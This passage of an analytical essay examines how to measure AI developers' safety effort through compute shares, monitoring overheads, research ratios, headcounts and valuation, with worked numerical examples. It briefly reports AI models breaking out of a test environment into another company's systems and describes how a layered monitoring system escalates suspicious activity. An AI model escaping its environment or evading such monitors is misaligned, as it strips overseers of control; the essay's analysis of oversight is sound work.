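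A team that kept receiving 1–2% of OpenAI's total compute for all four years would have used between 0.4K and 0.8K. That is at least twice the amount due if the pledge meant 0.2K in all, and the top of the range equals the amount due under the first reading. The 1–2% figure, which people cite as proof of a broken promise, is good evidence of one for the first year. But on the assumed growth rate, the same share held for four years could have fulfilled the pledge.

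The pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to meet it on the company-wide reading. Even if it had provided none of the compute before the fourth year, the full 0.8K would be only 3% of that year's compute. A developer that counted all its safety work could probably reach 3% without changing anything.

Safety's share of compute also depends on whether a developer measures compute in chip-hours, calculations performed or dollars. If 2% of a company's chips work on safety, and they are old models that do a third as much work per hour as the others, safety gets 2% of the chip-hours but only about 0.7% of the calculations. The dollar share would fall between the two if old chips were cheaper to rent, but by less than their lower performance would suggest. A pledge tied to compute secured by a certain date makes this problem worse, because the developer can honour it with the same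 ageing machines for years.

The base was small by current standards. The New Yorker article valued the promised 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars, which implies that OpenAI had secured more than $5 billion of compute. This was a lot in 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on compute, according to Epoch AI. But a billion dollars is only 0.13% of the $750 billion that OpenAI reportedly plans to spend through 2030, and 20% of that plan would be $150 billion.

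### Safeguards that run with the product

The 2023 pledge was for research, and a manager can set a research compute budget in advance. The compute used by safeguards on a running model depends on how much the model runs, so developers usually state it as an overhead, which is the extra compute divided by the compute of the work being checked.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed how much extra computing power a new monitoring system needs. The company had begun to watch its riskiest work more closely after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The system adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra computing power.

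According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, the monitoring system starts with detectors that need little computing power. They examine the model's internal activity token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to specialised AI agents, and then to more powerful ones if needed. Monitoring is compulsory when OpenAI trains models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) or tests them with tools, provided the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also compulsory whenever anyone runs Astra, the more advanced model that OpenAI was then preparing.

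The 20% overhead is easy to mistake for the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety. The full headline of the Xataka article makes this mistake by stating that AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment. But the article explains that OpenAI does not claim to spend 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment, and that the overhead varies a lot with the type of work.

Converting an overhead to a share of total compute takes two steps. The first is to add the safeguard's compute to the denominator. If a task needs 100 units and monitoring adds 20, monitoring is 20 out of 120, or 16.7%. The second is to account for how much of the work is monitored. If the monitored work is half of the compute OpenAI uses for everything except monitoring, monitoring adds 10 units to every 100, which is 9.1% of the total. If it is a quarter, the share is 4.8%, and if it is a tenth,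 2.0%. The share could therefore be almost anything below 17%.

In October 2025, OpenAI had reported a similar figure in a different form. It said safety reasoning, the use of a model to check content against written policies, had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. A 16% share is the same as a 19% overhead, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are closer than they look. But the two figures cover different things. The 16% was a maximum for particular products, and "total" most likely meant the compute used to run those products, not all the compute OpenAI owned.

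Overheads can also fall sharply when engineers find a more efficient method. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations using a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic reported that the version it described in early 2025 added about 24% to the compute needed to run Claude, and a year later it reported about 1% for a new version. Much of the saving came from reusing signals that Claude already produces. A detector that needs very little compute reads these signals in every conversation, and a classifier that needs more compute examines only the suspicious ones. By Anthropic's account, the new version was also harder to defeat.

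Screening fell from 19% to 1% of the compute for running Claude because Anthropic developed screening that needed less compute and, apparently, worked better. Anyone who used that share to measure commitment would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had nearly given up on screening.

Having more customers has the opposite effect on the share of compute used for safety. Suppose a developer uses 30 units of compute to serve customers, 6 to monitor that traffic, 4 for safety research and 60 for all other research. In the second row of the table below, customers' use triples. In the third row, a better design also cuts the monitoring overhead from 20% to 1%.

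| | Customers | Monitoring | Safety research | Other research | All safety, share of total | Safety research, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 10% | 4.0% |
| Customers' use triples | 90 | 18 | 4 | 60 | 13% | 2.3% |
| Overhead also falls to 1% | 90 | 0.9 | 4 | 60 | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The researchers have the same 4 units of compute throughout, but the safety share rises from 10% to 13% because the product sells well, then falls to 3.2% because of the engineers' work. A developer that published only the combined share could report an increase in safety compute while its safety research shrank relative to everything else.

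A share of total compute is much more informative if the developer reports safety research separately from running safeguards. Anthropic's 6% figure for a week in July is a share of research compute, so it already excludes the compute used to serve customers. For safeguards, overhead and coverage are both more useful than the share of total compute. Low overhead may mean the safeguards are well designed, but low coverage means that much of the work goes unchecked.

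### OpenAI's 5–10% shift

Besides adding monitoring in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest deployment-bound models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, Constantin reports. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes this as a shift of resources towards safety. In remarks quoted by thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman told Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

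Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5–10% of compute had moved from training to safety. This is potentially a much larger commitment than the 2023 pledge. Assuming compute triples each year, 5% of OpenAI's total for the fourth year alone would be 1.35K, well above the 0.8K that the pledge required over four years on its more generous reading.

But the number is hard to interpret without knowing its base. A shift of 5–10% of total compute would be very large, while a shift of 5–10% of the compute previously used for training would be only 2.5–5% of the total if training took half of it.

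It also matters whether 5–10% is the increase in safety's share or its new share. The word "moved" suggests an increase. If safety had 2% of total compute before, an increase of 5 to 10 percentage points would bring it to 7–12%. If 5–10% is the new share, the increase was only 3 to 8 points.

The annual share also depends on how long the shift lasted. Assuming level use over the year, a shift of 5–10% of total compute for three months would add only 1.3–2.5% of the year's compute. OpenAI had described the pause in reinforcement learning as temporary, and some of the compute may have gone back to training when the pause ended.

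The monitoring system might account for the whole shift. With an overhead of 20%, monitoring would take 5% of total compute if it covered about 26% of OpenAI's other work, and 10% if it covered about 56%. Coverage on that scale is plausible for a company that says most of its compute goes to research, although not all research involves the advanced models that require monitoring. Altman also mentioned alignment research, so researchers presumably gained something, but their gain could have been small if most of the compute went to monitoring. In that case, a detector that used less compute could return much of the 5–10% to training without reducing how closely OpenAI monitors its models.

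## Share of research and development, and the ratio to capabilities work

A developer can keep customer traffic out of the calculation by comparing safety research only with other research. The result then doesn't change when a product becomes popular or when engineers find a cheaper way to screen its users.

People compare safety research with capabilities research using either a share or a ratio. If S is the resources for safety research and C is the resources for capabilities research, both measured in either money or compute, then safety's share of research is S/(S+C) and its ratio to capabilities work is S/C. A share of s is equivalent to a ratio of s/(1−s), and a ratio of r is equivalent to a share of r/(1+r).

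| Safety's share of research, S/(S+C) | Ratio to capabilities work, S/C |
|---|---|
| 6% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 300% |

Confusing the share with the ratio hardly matters at 6%, where the two are close, but it matters a lot at higher levels. A share of one third means one dollar for safety for every two dollars for capabilities, while a ratio of one third means one dollar for every three, which is a share of only 25%. For the same spending, the ratio is always higher than the share, and it has no upper limit.

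These formulas assume that all research is either safety or capabilities work, but some is neither, such as fitting an existing model into a spreadsheet program. If a developer uses 6 units for safety, 84 for capabilities and 10 for this kind of product work, safety is 6.0% of all research but 6.7% of safety and capabilities research together. S/C is 7.1% whether or not the product work is included. This is an advantage of S/C, because a developer can't change it by counting more or less of its product work as research.

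### A third of the research budget

The best-known target for safety's share of research comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the paper called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. On the estimates given earlier, a third of Anthropic's research and development expense for the first half of 2026 would have been between $2.0 billion and $3.8 billion, or 12% to 23% of its revenue.

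A developer that starts with safety at 6% of research could reach a third in very different ways:

| | Safety | Capabilities | All research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Move resources from capabilities to safety | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Add safety work and leave capabilities alone | 47 | 94 | 141 |
| Cut capabilities and leave safety alone | 6 | 12 | 18 |

To meet the target with a fixed research budget, the developer has to cut capabilities work by 29%. If it leaves capabilities work unchanged, it needs nearly eight times as much safety work, and its research budget grows by 41%. It could also meet the target by cutting capabilities work by 87% and adding no safety work. No company is likely to do that just to meet the target, but a smaller cut could easily happen if a developer slowed down for other reasons.

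The target covers "ethical use" as well as safety. A developer might read that phrase to include work on privacy or on bias against particular groups, which many safety totals leave out. The target also concerns budgets, so a 6% share of compute isn't strictly comparable with it.

How much safety research must grow to reach a given share of research also depends on whether the extra resources come from inside the research budget. Gan, an economist, models a developer that starts with 50% of its total compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety is then 9.1% of research. If the extra compute comes from capabilities research, safety reaches a third of research when it has 18% of total compute. If it comes from serving customers, capabilities research stays at 50%, so safety needs 25% of total compute to reach a third, and the compute left for customers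 falls from 45% to 25%.

A developer that takes safety compute from customers therefore has to add more of it to reach the same ratio than one that takes it from capabilities research. If Gan's developer raises safety's share of total compute by ten points, to 15%, safety's share of research rises to 27% when the points come from capabilities research and to 23% when they come from customers.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

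Safety work accounted for 6% of Anthropic's research compute and 12% of the portion that AI agents directed. These are rare published figures for safety's share of research. Anthropic released them on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that outsiders track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic said it would expect its own numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down.

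Both figures cover the week of 13–20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities work when the work advanced safety and capabilities equally.

Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, which is surely true of much of the work. A researcher can spend a month studying the inside of a finished model on a few chips, while a training run can occupy a whole data centre. A compute share would make that month of research look trivial.

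Training runs also make a weekly figure unstable. If a developer's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week, its other experiments use 34, and its current training run uses 60, safety gets 6% of research compute. When the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers, safety's share rises to 15%, although the safety researchers still use 6 units. Anthropic presents its measurement as a way to see how a company's priorities change over time, but for that purpose it would have to average over at least one full cycle of model development.

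If safety was 12% of AI-driven research compute and 6% of all research compute, AI-driven research used at most about half of all research compute, because it can't have used more safety compute than the whole company did. If it had used a quarter of all research compute, it would have accounted for half of the safety compute, and safety's share of the remaining research would have been 4%.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say why the AI-driven share was higher. Safety researchers may rely on agents more than their colleagues do. Or people may still launch the largest training runs themselves, which would keep the biggest item of capabilities compute out of the AI-driven total. In that case, the 12% would reflect how Anthropic classifies its training runs and would be weak evidence of any special effort on safety.

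News outlets changed these figures when they reported them. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" had gone to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Readers would naturally take this as a share of all the company's compute. Training, research and internal use made up about 66% of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026, so 6% of research compute is about 4% of the total. The article also changed the numerator from safety research to monitoring. Anthropic reported on its monitoring of agents in the same post, which may explain the confusion.

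EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) uses the right denominator for the 6%, but reports the 12% as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research. That would make the 12% a measure of automation, not safety. Reuters, Infobae, The Indian Express and Bloomberg's looser version all treat it as a safety share, so EconoTimes is probably wrong about the 12%.

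### A full account of compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish a breakdown of all their compute, perhaps every two weeks. A company would log each job its chips run, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. An outside auditor would check the result. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

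Their invented example assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research and 4% to other research. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% serves customers in conversations that the company later uses for training. Safeguard classifiers take 4%, and 7% is idle. If all the other research is safety work, the example produces at least five safety ratios:

| Counted as safety | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
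| Safety research | Total compute | 4.0% |
| Safety research | All research | 5.9% |
| Safety research | Capabilities research | 6.3% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Total compute | 8.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Capabilities research | 12.5% |

The highest figure is about three times the lowest. The 12.5% figure resembles the mismatches described earlier, because it compares research plus a running safeguard with research alone. It would still make an attractive headline, and a company could defend it as a comparison between compute used for safety and compute used to make models more powerful.

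Assuming that all the other research is safety work could overstate safety's share, since some of that research could be product development that makes models neither safer nor more capable. It could also understate the share, because any safety research that also advances capabilities is counted in the 64%.

Dean and Larsen also give a version in which the company has slowed its development, with capabilities research taking only 20% of compute and customers getting 51%. They are mainly interested in the fall in capabilities research, but it also has a large effect on the safety ratios. If other research stayed at 4% of compute, its share of research would rise from 5.9% to 17%, and S/C would rise from 6.3% to 20%. The company would be halfway to the one-third target without having given its safety researchers any more compute.

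Developers could realistically slow down by moving resources out of risky activities. IFP, a think tank, proposes giving them incentives to do this if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. The resources could go to research that makes further automation safer, or to serving customers and developing new applications. Either move would count as pacing under IFP's proposal and would raise safety's share of research, but only the first necessarily adds safety work.

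The higher percentage isn't necessarily misleading. With capabilities research down by more than two-thirds, safety researchers would probably have fewer new abilities to test and fewer new models to study, so the same 4% might cover them better. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether it would, because that depends on the risks. A developer that reported the rise to 17% should at least publish the amount of safety compute as well, so that readers could see that this amount hadn't changed.

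### Where safety research ends

All of these ratios depend on which research counts as safety. This can be hard to decide, because a lot of safety research also makes models more useful. A well-known example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop this method to give AI systems goals that are difficult to write down, and it later made ChatGPT much better at following instructions.

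Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities a possible limit on capabilities compute would cover. They want restricting those activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the restriction. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

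Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it would let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. Their definition leaves out "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", although they would consider dropping either exception if it proved too hard to judge. They would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than leave work that speeds up progress outside the limit.

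That preference makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but it biases a safety ratio downwards, because every doubtful project adds to C and only the remainder counts as S. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable when the aim is to restrict compute, but it would be a serious omission in a measure of safety effort because, as Anthropic notes, safety research tends to use little compute.

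Two developers could follow rules that sound equally cautious and still produce figures that aren't comparable. Anthropic counted work as capabilities if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities if it had any positive effect on capabilities, though their definition of other research allows minimal effects. A project that is mostly about safety but makes models slightly better at coding would presumably be safety work under Anthropic's rule and probably capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's. Anthropic's 6% would likely be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule, perhaps much lower.

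Small changes to the boundary between safety and capabilities research have a large effect on both measures because safety is the smaller category. If a reviewer moved 4 points of compute in Dean and Larsen's example from capabilities to safety, only one-sixteenth of capabilities research would be reclassified, but S would double from 4 to 8 while C fell from 64 to 60. Safety's share of research would double from 5.9% to 11.8%. S/C would rise slightly more, from 6.3% to 13.3%, because its denominator would also shrink.

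Honest mistakes can distort the ratios too. Suppose the people classifying the work get 5% of each category wrong, counting 0.2 points of safety research as capabilities and 3.2 points of capabilities research as safety. Safety then appears to have 7.0 points of compute instead of 4, and its share of research appears to be 10.3%. The figure for capabilities research falls only from 64 points to 61.

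Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error in a compute disclosure to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to mislead. That error is tolerable for their purpose, because the slowdown they want to verify would cut capabilities research from 64% of compute to 20%. It may be far too large for measuring safety research. If the error is 6 points of total compute, it exceeds the 4% that goes to other research.

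Outsiders would also find it harder to verify how a developer splits its research compute between safety and capabilities than to verify research's share of total compute. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is harder.

A developer could avoid some of the argument by giving dual-purpose work its own category. If 10 of the 64 points in the example served both aims, it could report 4 points of safety research, 10 of dual-purpose research and 54 of capabilities research. Safety's share would be 5.9% if none of the dual-purpose work counted and 20.6% if all of it did. This range is wide, but it is more informative than either number alone, and readers could decide for themselves how much of the dual-purpose work to count.

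The overlap also matters for targets. In Gan's model, a regulator can commit to a fixed split of compute before knowing how well safety research works, and loses little by doing so as long as safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. When it does, the loss depends on how large the spillover turns out to be. The model relies on many assumptions, but it gives a good reason to be careful with a one-third rule that lets developers count dual-purpose research toward the third.

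### Money and compute as units

Bengio and his co-authors proposed a share of budgets, while Anthropic, Dean and Larsen use compute. The share that goes to safety can be quite different under the two measures, because safety research seems to use fewer chips per researcher than capabilities research.

Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending allows a rough comparison. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. It calls these estimates somewhat speculative.

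If each company had given safety 6% of its research compute and 20% of its staff spending, safety would have received 9.5% of research spending (research compute plus staff) at MiniMax, 10% at Z.ai and 12% at Anthropic. The 6% and 20% are invented, and the results are rough because some employees don't do research and Anthropic's total includes costs other than staff. But a developer in this position could truthfully report safety's share as either 6% of research compute or about 10% of research spending.

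Measuring in money counts researchers as well as chips, and boards approve budgets in money. But like a share of operating cost, a share of research and development spending changes with the price of compute. If that price had doubled at MiniMax and nothing else had changed, the safety share in the invented example would have fallen from 9.5% to 8.0%, because most of the safety spending is on people. Safety's share of compute would have stayed at 6%.

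The choice of unit also affects how hard the one-third target is to reach. Staff made up only 25% of this measure of research spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, so even if every employee had worked on safety, their pay alone would not have reached a third. If half of MiniMax's staff had worked on safety, the company would also have had to give safety 28% of its research compute to reach the target. If safety research needs less compute than other research, MiniMax's safety teams might have struggled to use that much well.

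## Share of staff

Outsiders can estimate safety's share of a developer's staff without seeing its budget, using job titles on LinkedIn, team descriptions in job advertisements and author lists on research papers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI systems are taking over AI research and the effects of this. It suggests that outside groups could start estimating two of them from public sources, one of which is researcher headcount. A company could easily produce a much better figure, because it already records how many people it employs in each role.

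Public information about who works on safety is patchy. Many engineers at AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", which could describe someone who studies deception in models or someone who makes them run faster. Author lists leave out people who build safeguards but never publish, and they include visitors. Chan and colleagues' paper has five authors, two of whom did the work as seasonal fellows at GovAI, a research organisation, so a count of authors would overstate its permanent staff.

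### Who counts as safety staff

Suppose a developer employs 2,000 people. Half of them are technical staff, including 400 AI researchers and 60 security engineers. Fifty of the researchers belong to safety teams, and another 40 work in other teams but spend a quarter of their time on safety. The other half of the company includes 80 trust-and-safety workers, who deal with abuse by users, and 30 policy staff.

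| Counted as safety staff | Number | Share of all staff | Share of technical staff | Share of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of safety research teams | 50 | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Full-time equivalents in safety research | 60 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Everyone who does any safety research | 90 | 4.5% | 9% | 22.5% |
| Safety research teams and security | 110 | 5.5% | 11% | – |
| Safety research teams, security, trust and safety, and policy | 220 | 11% | – | – |

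A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work, so the 40 part-timers count as 10 full-time equivalents. A dash means some of the people in the numerator are not in the denominator. The highest share is nine times the lowest, and a company could defend any of the shares.

The number of AI researchers is the best denominator for comparing safety research with capabilities research. Chan and colleagues would leave out people who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff. That way, safety's share doesn't fall just because a company hires more salespeople. But the total number of employees is often the only denominator a company publishes.

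The numerator is harder to define. Trust-and-safety workers who stop customers from using a model for fraud are preventing harm from AI, and so are security engineers who protect the model's weights. But the same engineers might also protect payroll records, and policy staff might both draft safety standards and lobby against safety bills. A measure of the effort that goes into alignment research should leave out all three groups.

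Contractors can make the ratio meaningless. Facebook's 40,000 safety and security workers in 2021 equaled about 63% of its roughly 63,000 employees, but the 40,000 included outside moderators, who weren't counted as employees.

### Olson's estimate and the index surveys

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the columnist Parmy Olson used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to argue that they neglect safety. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

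The airliners on those routes typically seat between 250 and 400 people. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the company had about 3,200 employees at the end of March 2026. Even if everyone on Olson's flight had worked at Anthropic, they would have been 8% to 12% of its staff. If they had worked at several companies, they would have been a much smaller share of those companies' combined staff.

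Olson also wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. She is probably right that the imbalance is large, but a headcount doesn't measure it in money. Much of the money for capabilities work goes to chips, so a company could split its researchers equally between safety and capabilities and still spend far more on capabilities.

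Developers could replace such estimates with exact figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) roughly how many full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers worked in each technical safety team. It told them to count each person once, by primary team. Under that rule, the hypothetical developer would report 50 people and leave out the part-time work of the other 40.

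The survey also asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. One of its examples of product safety was training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a company could list employees as product safety staff even if their work mostly makes the product more useful.

Anthropic named its teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" work, which probes models for dangerous abilities. It said it had other teams too, but didn't give a staff number for any team. The survey let companies skip questions, and Anthropic may have had trouble deciding who counted as safety staff. But if it can count its employees for a prospectus, it could surely have given an approximate figure.

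By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had returned the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI had not, and the index reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that xAI has no safety staff, because a company that doesn't answer surveys may have staff outsiders can't see.

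### Two reassignments at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He didn't specify the denominator. He included informing the public and advocating regulation in those efforts, so the numerator would cover policy and communications staff as well as researchers.

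More definite numbers are available for two staff moves at Anthropic. In August 2026, the company reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. On 30 November, when it also announced a six-week training delay, it said it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that these employees include some senior technical team leaders and that the projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to such projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

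The August move was equivalent to 2.8% of the 5,300 staff employed at the end of September, and the November move to at least 1.9%. International Business Times UK doesn't give a separate figure for technical staff. If half of the employees were technical, the shares of technical staff would be 5.7% and at least 3.8%. If 30% were, they would be 9.4% and at least 6.3%.

The September headcount is also slightly wrong for both moves. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate, it would have had about 4,900 employees at the end of August and 6,200 at the end of November, so the shares of all staff would be 3.1% and 1.6%.

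At that rate, Anthropic was adding more than 400 people a month, so the 100 people it reassigned in November equaled about a week of hiring. Suppose safety staff had been 10% of the 6,200, or 620 people. The reassignment would have raised their share to 11.6%. If no later recruits joined the safety staff, the share would fall back to 10% in less than two and a half months.

The safety share also depends on what the reassigned engineers do. Reliability work mostly keeps a service running and does little to prevent harm from AI. If the 150 engineers had split evenly among security, reliability and privacy, and only security counted as safety work, the August move would have added 50 safety staff, or 0.9% of employees.

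As with compute, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff depends on where the extra safety staff come from. Suppose a developer has 300 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 30%. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety raises the ratio to 44%, while moving 100 product engineers to safety raises it to 40%. The first move also takes people away from the work that creates new risks. The earlier transfer of dozens of people from Anthropic's training teams was at least partly a move from capabilities to safety, while the August transfer of product engineers probably wasn't.

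Companies have a reason to publicise moving staff to safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He believes this pushes competitors to copy the practice. If he is right, announcing that 100 people have moved to safety could improve safety at other companies too. It could also encourage a competitor to relabel its engineers as safety staff without changing their work.

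### Why staff and compute shares differ

Safety research tends to need less compute per person than other research, so safety's share of a developer's researchers can be much higher than its share of research compute. If p is safety's share of researchers, and k is the average compute used by a safety researcher divided by the average used by the developer's other researchers, then safety's share of research compute is pk/(pk + 1 − p).

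The table applies this formula to a 6% share of research compute, which is what Anthropic reported for a week in July.

| Compute per safety researcher, compared with other researchers | Safety's share of researchers |
|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 39% |

These figures show that a company could truthfully say it gives safety 6% of its research compute and a fifth of its researchers. They are not estimates of Anthropic's staffing, because k is unknown.

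The gap can also result from neglect. A low k might mean that safety researchers choose to study small models, or that managers keep refusing their requests for chips. Managers repeatedly refused such requests from OpenAI's superalignment team, according to people who worked with it. Adding researchers to the team would have raised safety's share of staff but left each researcher with even less computing power.

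Some safety work uses a great deal of compute per person, such as running thousands of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a model. If enough of a company's safety work is like this, k rises above one and safety's share of staff falls below its share of compute.

### What automation does to a headcount

AI systems now do much of the work that these headcounts are supposed to measure. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who moves to a safety team now can therefore produce far more code than one who moved two years ago could at the time.

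Counting each engineer as 45 engineers would be a mistake, because writing code is only part of research. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is far less than a 45-fold increase, although the periods and measures differ.

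Automation hasn't reduced Anthropic's headcount so far. In March 2025, Amodei warned employees that automation might lead the company to slow hiring to avoid layoffs, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). The company has since grown several times over. Chan and colleagues explain that this can happen because people may become more valuable while AI systems still depend on them for some tasks, such as choosing a research direction. A stable or rising headcount is therefore weak evidence that people still do most of the research.

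Counting AI agents as staff doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic reportedly has roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents, nearly six for every employee. If safety had 10% of the employees and 5% of the agents, its share of the combined workforce would be 5.8%, so the human headcount would hardly affect the result. Agents also aren't a consistent unit. One might run for a minute on a small model and another for days on a large one, and a company could double the number of agents in an afternoon. The compute that agents use is a better measure of their work than their number.

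Automation may also help some teams more than others. Suppose 20% of researchers work on safety, and AI tools make them 1.5 times as productive while making everyone else three times as productive. Safety's share of effective research effort is then 11%. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. They suggest asking researchers in different teams how much time AI tools save them, although people's own estimates can be unreliable.

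Security may be an exception, because AI systems are well suited to finding software flaws. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called that scale typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers divide their time among tasks such as designing experiments, writing code and checking the work of AI systems. This would show changes that don't appear in team lists. If 1,000 capabilities researchers each spent another tenth of their time checking AI-written work, the extra checking would equal 100 full-time jobs, about the size of the November reassignment, without anyone changing teams. Much of that checking would be ordinary quality control, so only some of it would count as safety work. The software would also miss time spent thinking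 away from screens, and employees might reasonably object to being tracked.

Another of their measures, the capital share of research spending, shows how much a staff ratio still matters. It is the cost of research compute divided by all research spending, including pay. In the earlier MiniMax example, the capital share was about 75%, and safety got 9.5% of research spending. If the capital share rose to 90% and safety still got 20% of pay and 6% of compute, it would get 7.4% of research spending, much closer to its share of compute. A rising capital share can be a sign of automation, but Chan and colleagues note that it can also come from larger training runs, a change in chip prices or waste.

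If automation eventually does reduce headcounts, safety's share of staff could rise only because AI agents have replaced other staff, which would be worrying. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and 800 other researchers, then replaces half of the others with AI agents that do the same work. Safety's share of researchers rises from 20% to 33%, although the amounts of safety and capabilities research stay the same. The company also has 400 fewer people who might notice when an AI system makes a mistake.

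## Share of company valuation

Safety spending looks smaller against a company's valuation than against any other common base. A valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth to its owners. In theory it equals all the profit the company will ever make for them, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. If P₁ is next year's profit, P₂ the profit in the year after, and r the yearly return that investors require, then the valuation V is

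V = P₁/(1+r) + P₂/(1+r)² + P₃/(1+r)³ + …

Nobody knows those profits, so people multiply the price of one share by the number of shares. The price comes from the latest funding round for a private company and from the stock exchange for a listed one.

People can disagree even about how many shares to count. A fully diluted count includes shares that haven't been issued yet but that employees and others have a right to receive. At its offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding and $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The invented developer from earlier, which spends $300 million on safety every six months, would have annual safety spending equal to 0.055% of the first valuation or 0.040% of the second.

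Professional estimates differ at least as much. The Tech Portal reports that the research firm Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 per share, while Melius Research set a target of $155 within two years. If investors require a 10% annual return, that target is worth $128 today, 39% above Morningstar's estimate.

### One year's spending and a lifetime of profit

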